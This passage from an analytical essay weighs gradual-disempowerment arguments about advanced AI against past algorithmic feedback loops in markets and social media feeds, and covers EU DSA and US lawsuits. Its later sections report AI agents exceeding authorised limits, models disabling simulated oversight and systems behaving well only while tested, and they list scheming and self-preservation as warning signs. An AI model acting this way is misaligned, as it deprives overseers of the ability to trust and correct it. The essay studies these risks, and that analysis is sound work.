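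A formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the change could come slowly or all at once. Under certain conditions, companies that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if every company uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human companies at the same time. For example, suppose a human company can make a product for $100 and buyers care only about price. The human company is safe while a machine-only rival's cost is $101, but loses all its customers when that cost drops to $99.

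### Societies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think a more important part is that these systems cannot run without people. Their argument can be put in five steps:

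1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both of these ties weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
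5. Failure in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.

If this continues far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments to workers have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because other people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it, and the buyers have money mainly because they do useful work too. If AI did the work, that money would by default go elsewhere. Governments also depend on their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse to obey.

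Kulveit and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. If AI systems could also carry and spread ideas, this limit would weaken. They mention "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same personality with little prompting. This feedback loop between people and AI systems did little harm.

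Kulveit and colleagues use feeds and markets as early, partial examples in their paper. They say that recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive and that creators adapt their work to the algorithms' quirks. They also list trading algorithms among the systems to which people have already delegated some choices, and suggest that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

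In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or a basic income but have less and less say in what the economy does. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI activity outbids people for land and energy until they can no longer afford basic goods.

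### Ownership, resistance and time to respond

One objection is that people would still own the machines. Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, in an interview. If people own all the AI systems and receive the profits, they do not become poorer as a group. Some models leave this possibility out. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, and assumes that the human wage declines exponentially as AI does more of the work:

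wage = starting wage × e^(−λa),

where a is AI's share of labour and λ is the speed of the decline. If λ is 2, the starting wage is 1 and AI labour always earns 1 (invented values), then people who do half the work receive only 27% of the income from it. By this measure, however, a wealthy retiree who lives on dividends has no economic power at all.

Ownership is therefore a good answer to the claim that people must become poor, but a weaker answer to the claim that they lose control. Shareholders control a company only while they can understand what it is doing and a government enforces their rights. There may also be few of them. If a small group owned most of the AI and ruled everyone else, people outside the group would have lost control, but somebody would have chosen that outcome.

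Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies usually fight over technologies that threaten people's livelihoods, and those conflicts can slow or redirect the change. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and his co-authors do explain why resistance might fail: strikes lose their force when employers can replace workers with AI, and companies can spend their growing profits on changing public opinion. But these reasons show only that resistance could fail, and give little indication of how strong it would be. Jedlička nonetheless thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause serious upheaval, much as fear of a bank's failure can cause a run that brings it down.

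Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that culture has so far had to keep people productive and alive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But he does not think handing decisions to AI is always a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might help them get more of what they want. He also suggests that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, whereas a sudden takeover by AI might leave them no time to respond.

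This second point is strong as long as people keep the means to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts depending on AI, or having little influence at some moment, as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. A town that lets software run its buses can still hire drivers, but this will be harder if nobody has learned to drive a bus in 30 years. Gradual change gives people time to respond, but they may lose the skills they would need during that time.

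*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, proposes a company-like legal form for AI agents. In response to the worry that this would speed up disempowerment, it argues that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, and that protections against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. But Kulveit and his co-authors expect political protections such as voting and regulation to weaken, so this reply works only if governments act while their citizens still have influence over them.

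### Whether good advice would be enough

Critics of both Critch and Kulveit argue that capable, honest AI assistants would foresee the danger and could warn their users and help them negotiate an agreement. A participant in the exchange with Critch argued that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and that they would have the motive and the means to stop the competition if their own AI advisers told them it was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competition between cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

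The critics' argument is strong against scenarios in which everyone is taken by surprise, but weaker when people understand the problem and none can solve it alone. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* point to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and have still done too little. Better advice can help people find an agreement that suits everyone, but it cannot create one if some expect to gain by refusing.

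Intent alignment would make many of the most powerful systems serve the companies, armies and government agencies that deploy them. These institutions may pursue growth or their own survival at the public's expense. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens any AI that could organise an effective protest. A law-abiding assistant might also refuse to help people destabilise a government, however badly it needed reform.

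A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, which means letting people correct a system, would solve this kind of problem. It would remove one obstacle, because no AI would resist when people changed course. But if many rivals each had a corrigible system, each would still be afraid to be the first to slow down. A system that learns from users' approval also might not give honest advice. In Oberman's model, such an adviser can gain by making people rely on it more, although a system that did this would not be intent-aligned.

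Intent alignment would therefore largely defeat Christiano's argument, which assumes that AI systems lack it. It would weaken Critch's, because aligned systems would report the harms of competition and might help people reduce them. It would weaken Kulveit's least, because a government can stop needing its citizens even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

### What could be observed, and how much people have delegated

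A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wished its scenarios and empirical claims were more concrete. The three arguments do have consequences that people could look for well before any final loss of control.

| Argument | Signs that would support it | Signs that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Official measures improve while independent checks do not, and AI trained on approval does more of the checking | Institutions repair bad proxies as fast as AI spreads |
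| Critch | Cautious companies lose business to automated ones, and countries loosen their rules to compete | Rivals agree to slow down and keep the agreement |
| Kulveit | Citizens' influence on government declines as the state depends less on their work and taxes | Labour's share of income falls, but citizens' influence does not |

States that get much of their revenue from oil offer a partial test of the last argument, because they too depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Oil income may be more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

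Wages are a less reliable sign. In Kulveit and his co-authors' simplified trajectory, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. Rising wages would therefore not rule out their argument, and a modest fall could have many other causes.

There is no good measure of how much economic decision-making people have handed to AI. National accounts record how much companies pay workers, but not whether a person or a program chose a supplier or approved a loan. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people had delegated only a small amount of choice to algorithms, for trading, logistics and product recommendation, and still guided most economic activity themselves. AI has advanced considerably since that judgement.

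Well-documented cases of delegation are mostly narrow. Petrol stations let software set their prices, and feed algorithms determine what billions of people see, but a manager can still switch off the software or change its objective. Figures from AI companies about how much of their own work AI does would not establish that delegation is broader. The companies report these figures themselves and benefit from impressive ones, and AI can do most of the work on a project while people make all the important decisions. A useful survey would measure how many decisions nobody reviews and how quickly the firm could return them to people.

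Research on individual users faces a similar difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people actually use language models, and notes that following an AI's advice is not in itself a sign of it, since someone who accepts a correct tax calculation has lost nothing. According to the paper, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If such teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy could drift away from what people want, even if a person still approves every decision.

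## What the cases share and how far they resemble advanced AI

The table compares the cases with advanced AI as Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and his colleagues describe it. The column on who could stop each loop includes anyone with the power to do so, even if they didn't want to.

| Case | Who set the objective | Was the outcome foreseen? | How fast the loop ran | Who could stop it | Did the harm reverse? | How firm the evidence is |
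|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Pension funds and their advisers | Not its scale | Days | Exchanges and the funds | Partly, from the next day | Good on who sold, disputed on how much it mattered |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Each fund for itself | No | Days | Each fund, but only its own sales | Mostly, for funds that held on | Inferred from simulations |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Many separate firms | No | Minutes | The exchange | Mostly, within half an hour | Very good on events, disputed on causes |
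| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Exchanges | The mechanism was in their rules | Minutes | Exchanges | Not for traders who lost their positions | Good for one exchange |
| Pricing software | Sellers and software firms | Unclear | Probably months or years | Sellers | No sign of it | Good in simulations, indirect in real markets |
| Facebook's ranking, 2018 | Facebook | Not at first, but staff knew within a year | Months | Facebook | Partly, after later changes | Good on what staff knew, weak on politics |
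| Myanmar | Facebook for the feed, the army for its campaign | Local groups gave warnings | Years | Facebook for the feed, the generals for the violence | No | Good on the violence, weak on the feed's part in it |
| YouTube's recommendations | YouTube | Apparently not | Years | YouTube | Recommended viewing of borderline videos fell | Good for recent years, weak before 2019 |
| X's ranked feed, 2023 | X | Unknown | Weeks | X, or users for themselves | Not when users switched the ranking off | One good experiment |
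| Advanced AI, as argued | Companies and governments | Yes, by some writers | Months to decades | People at first, later perhaps nobody | No | Arguments and simple models |

In the financial crashes, prices moved within minutes or days, and exchanges recorded the trades. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading in 1987 and an automatic rule halted it in 2010, but nobody halted trading in 2007. Social media feeds influenced people over months or years, and researchers still dispute the effects. The companies that could have changed the feeds also earned money from them.

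Pricing software doesn't fit this division between markets and social media. It operates in markets, but its effects build up slowly, customers have trouble detecting them, and the sellers who could switch it off profit from them. It is better to divide the cases by whether a loop harms the people who can stop it. A crash costs many traders money and may drive customers away from the exchange, so the exchange has good reason to halt trading. Facebook's managers had much less reason to change a ranking that kept people commenting.

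By that standard, the advanced AI in Christiano's and Critch's stories mostly resembles a social media feed, though Critch's "flash war" is an exception. The AI makes its owners richer, and official figures may improve for years while people lose influence. An emergency stop works well when a single number, such as a price, shows everyone the trouble. Feeds have no such number, so restraining them has fallen to regulators and courts.

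### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and recommender systems, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, so it cannot choose posts based on what the software has inferred about the user.

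The option without profiling is a weak remedy for the problems researchers have measured. Users have to choose it, and many keep the default setting. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation, and X users who switched the ranking off would still see posts from accounts it had led them to follow. The duty to reduce risks reaches further because it applies to the feed most people use, but the company writes the first assessment of its own risks.

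The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, dealt with transparency before ranking. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it issued preliminary findings in October 2025 on researchers' access to TikTok's public data, and in December it closed a case on TikTok's advertising in return for binding commitments. It also fined X €120 million that month, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. None of these actions changed how a feed works, but outsiders need such data to judge what a feed does.

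In February 2026 the European Commission turned to design. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, explains the theory that constant new videos put people into "autopilot mode". In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion.

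The finding most directly about feedback loops came on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a loop in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads TikTok's software to recommend more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that users can mark a video "not interested", but in the Commission's view the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch than to what they ask for.

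A button that lets users ask for less of a subject can work and still make little difference. In an invented example, a feed gives each video 10 points multiplied by the share of it that the user is likely to watch, and subtracts 3 points if the user has asked for less on that subject. A user who has asked for less about dieting would probably watch 80% of a dieting video and 40% of a cooking video. The dieting video scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the cooking video scores 4, so the dieting video still comes first. If viewing time did not count, the dieting video would score −3 and the cooking video 0, so the cooking video would come first.

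The Commission suggests disabling viewing time as a signal, relying more on what users explicitly say they want, making the controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly. These changes might help someone who wants to stop seeing a subject. But YouTube began to favour viewing time partly because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. Most people also rarely rate what they see, so a feed that relied on ratings would have less information about most users, and video makers could exploit the new proxy.

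TikTok rejects the finding, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users had "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Commission's claim about how the software weighs signals should be fairly easy to check. Its claim that repeated exposure worsens eating disorders or anxiety is harder to establish, because people who already have these problems may seek out such videos, much as resentful viewers sought out extremist channels on YouTube. The Commission does not have to settle this completely, because a company can breach the DSA by failing to assess or reduce a risk.

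If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion. Even the maximum may be too small if it comes late. Suppose a feature brings in profit equal to 2% of annual turnover each year, and a regulator takes four years to punish it. By then the company has gained 8% of a year's turnover, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to pay the maximum. The Commission can also charge daily penalties to a company that ignores its decision, but these don't cover the years before the decision.

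### The American lawsuits over young users

In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Families, school districts and states have therefore sued over the platforms' design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, which they say keep young people hooked. The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims* reports more than 10,000 lawsuits against YouTube, Meta, Snap and TikTok in five years. The companies deny that their products caused the harms and argue that Section 230 covers many of the claims anyway.

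A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026, in the first trial of an individual's claim. The plaintiff was a young woman who said addiction to social media had led to her depression and anxiety. According to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026), the jury awarded her $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google, and both companies have appealed. The trial was a test case for more than 3,300 others in California's state courts.

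Settlements have kept most of the later test cases from reaching a verdict. Two teenagers were due to take Meta and Snap to trial in Los Angeles on 28 October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers, and Meta had settled with one. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the teenagers' lawyers announced five days after the trial date that Snap had settled with both, leaving only one teenager's claim against Meta.

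The largest change to a product came from the states. In August 2026, a week after a federal trial had begun, Meta agreed to pay nearly all of them up to $18 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General announced the agreement as still needing a court's approval. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the court entered the judgment at once. The main terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states:

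- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- hidden counts of likes and reactions by default;
- the option of a chronological feed without personalisation, which parents can make the default.

Meta says most of the terms last ten years, but the Illinois Attorney General says an independent auditor will check them for only five.

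These terms mainly limit how long the loop can run each day. Apart from the optional chronological feed, they leave Meta free to rank posts by engagement. The limits may be a sensible remedy for compulsive use, which the states complained about, but they would do little about a ranking that rewards political attacks. The payments are also small for Meta. At $1.8 billion a year, they are less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which Newsday puts at $201 billion.

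The settlement also addresses competition in an unusual way. Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar agreements with the states. It has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to accept restrictions like its own, plausibly because teenagers who reach Meta's time limit could open another app. Critch argues that competition often keeps companies from slowing down alone. The settlement gives them a legal way to slow down together, though it is not yet clear whether the others will join.

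Other cases are still open. New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement with Meta, and at least 27 states have sued TikTok. YouTube has reached a tentative agreement to pay school districts about $3 billion, according to unnamed people quoted by The Straits Times, but a majority of the districts must sign it. A trial brought by a school district in Tucson, Arizona, against Meta, TikTok and Snap is due to start in February. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four other school districts' claims (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

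None of this proves that feeds cause depression in young people generally, because a settlement may reflect the cost and risk of a trial, and a verdict about one woman concerns her circumstances. The cases are better evidence of how long outsiders take to act. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and obtained changes almost three years later, by which time a user who was 15 at the start was an adult.

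### Who compares feeds with advanced AI

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the campaign group the Center for Humane Technology, popularised the comparison in a 2023 talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI and said that humanity had lost. Their main concern was that a race to release chatbots would make them part of daily life before governments understood them, as competition for attention had done with social media. They made the same case with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in The New York Times that year.

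The slow progress of regulators and courts supports their point about timing. But "lost" is too strong if it means that feeds have taken over people's politics, since the experiments found small effects or none. If it means that the public could not change a product it disliked, Meta's settlement is a partial exception.

In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari used Myanmar to argue that Facebook's software had made fateful decisions about which posts to spread, and that a machine can do this without being conscious. He is right that no person needs to approve each recommendation. But Myanmar is poor evidence of how much such decisions matter, because nobody has measured how much ranking contributed to the violence.

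In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell used social media feeds to illustrate the danger of giving a machine a fixed objective that leaves out things people care about. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula is a good example, since it gave a cruel comment as many points as a kind one. The warning does not depend on Russell's further claim that the software makes its users more predictable, which nobody has demonstrated in a deployed system.

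### Companies chose the objectives

Critics can fairly reply that these were ordinary business decisions. Facebook's staff chose how many points a comment was worth, landlords chose to send their data to RealPage, and Waddell & Reed's staff chose to leave price out of their program's instructions. On this view, the cases support regulating companies but offer no particular lesson about AI.

The usual answer is that choosing an objective is different from choosing its effects. This is a reasonable answer for the flash crash and for the early months of Facebook's new ranking, when few people seem to have foreseen an angrier feed, but not once a company knows about the harm. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research showing that the company understood the risks to minors.

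The objection therefore defeats the claim that nobody chose what feeds did over the long run. It weakens Critch's and Kulveit's arguments much less, because they expect companies and governments to keep profitable systems even after learning that the systems do harm. Advanced AI will have owners too, and they could be in control of it while everyone else was not. Facebook could set its feed's weights whenever it liked, while political parties that disliked the results felt they had to adapt.

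### Nobody knows how to measure alignment

People who build recommender systems sometimes ask how to measure whether one is aligned with its users' interests. Almost everyone would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's suggestions to a random list, so these systems already meet a low standard of alignment. Higher standards are hard to apply, because people who say they want uplifting documentaries may spend the evening watching crime shows. If a service followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether it had served them better or worse. A company that relies on subscriptions can also argue that people would stop paying if it did not give them what they want.

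This is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims that feeds are misaligned, but researchers can detect particular failures without a complete measure. Milli and her co-authors found that Twitter's ranking favoured political tweets that readers said they did not want. The Commission's complaint about the "not interested" button suggests a simpler test, asking for fewer videos on a subject and counting how many still arrive. Another modest standard is whether users are better off than they would be with no recommender. Some people may not be, such as those who try to turn recommendations off because they spend more time on a site than they intended.

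The difficulty of measurement also supports Christiano's argument. It is hard to tell whether software that chooses films serves people well. Judging software that runs a company or a police force would be harder, because its effects would be more varied and take longer to appear. So the objection weakens the evidence that feeds have failed, but it is no reason to worry less about more powerful systems.

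### These programs do not plan or resist

Facebook's software did nothing to restore the weight of the "angry" reaction after the company cut it to zero, and the trading programs of 2010 did nothing to get round the five-second halt. In several incidents in 2026, however, AI agents pursuing a task acted outside the limits their developers had authorised.

Chin and colleagues cite seven warning signs from Tkeshelashvili and co-authors (2026) that people are losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal in new conditions, and drift in a model's behaviour. A feed that keeps retraining on its own results might show drift, and one that learned to change its users' tastes might count as manipulative. The cases include nothing comparable to the other five.

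Defenders of the analogy can answer that Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios do not need machines that resist control, because people who profit from the system or fear falling behind will resist on its behalf. Meta and Google, for example, have appealed against the Los Angeles verdict, and TikTok is contesting the Commission's findings. This is a fair answer, but the companies still have to obey a final court order, and their engineers can carry it out. Kulveit's scenario also depends on courts and governments coming to rely on AI, and the cases provide little evidence that they will.

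### The harms stayed limited

The stock markets recovered much of their losses, and the political effects of feeds were small where researchers could measure them. The deaths in Myanmar are an exception if the feed contributed to them. Someone could reasonably conclude that algorithmic loops tend to cause trouble that societies can withstand.

Many of the limits, however, came from outside the loop. In 1987 the Federal Reserve promised cash and companies bought back their own shares. In 2010 new buyers came in after the trading halt. Judges who do not depend on Facebook's feed approved the settlement with Meta. Independent decisions can keep a loop's growth limited, as an invented example shows. Suppose a loop would have a gain of 1.5 if everyone in it responded automatically, but people who ignore the loop make half of the decisions. The gain is then 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, and an initial shock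 grows to four times its size. If their share of the decisions falls to 30%, the gain becomes 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, and the growth has no limit within the model.

Past recoveries may therefore be a poor guide to a world in which the buyers, officials and judges all rely on similar software. That possibility is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that such a world is coming. AI could also help people respond more independently, for example by giving investors better information during a crash. How much it helped would depend on how similar the systems were and whether people could still act without them.

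### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The market cases, especially the flash crash, are good evidence that systems can do harm together even if each one works as intended. AI agents that trade or negotiate with one another could do the same, even if each faithfully serves its owner, and safety tests on single models would miss it.

The feeds support a more modest inference, that people who can correct a system may not do so. Facebook had the researchers, the evidence and a partial remedy, and still weighed the remedy against engagement. We can expect some companies to treat profitable AI the same way, especially where rivals would gain from their restraint. We cannot tell from these cases how often this would happen or whether the result would be permanent. In most of them, somebody could still have changed the software at any time.

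The cases are even less informative about AI that deceives people. Economists could detect learned collusion by forcing a price cut because the programs behaved in the test much as they did in the simulated market. Researchers could study YouTube with bots because, as far as anyone knows, its software did not behave differently when it was being audited. An AI system that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy for advanced AI lists awareness of being evaluated or monitored among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but nothing suggests that the company's 2018 feed had this ability.

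The deliberate deception in these cases was by people. British police arrested Sarao over his fake sell orders five years after the flash crash, and UN investigators published their analysis of the Myanmar army's covert pages seven years after the attacks on the Rohingya began. Oversight that works on simple programs can take years to catch someone who is trying to avoid it. But these people had human motives, and the police could arrest them or a company could ban them, so they are a rough guide at best to how an AI system would behave. Tests on AI systems themselves, such as those in which models disabled simulated oversight, provide better evidence.
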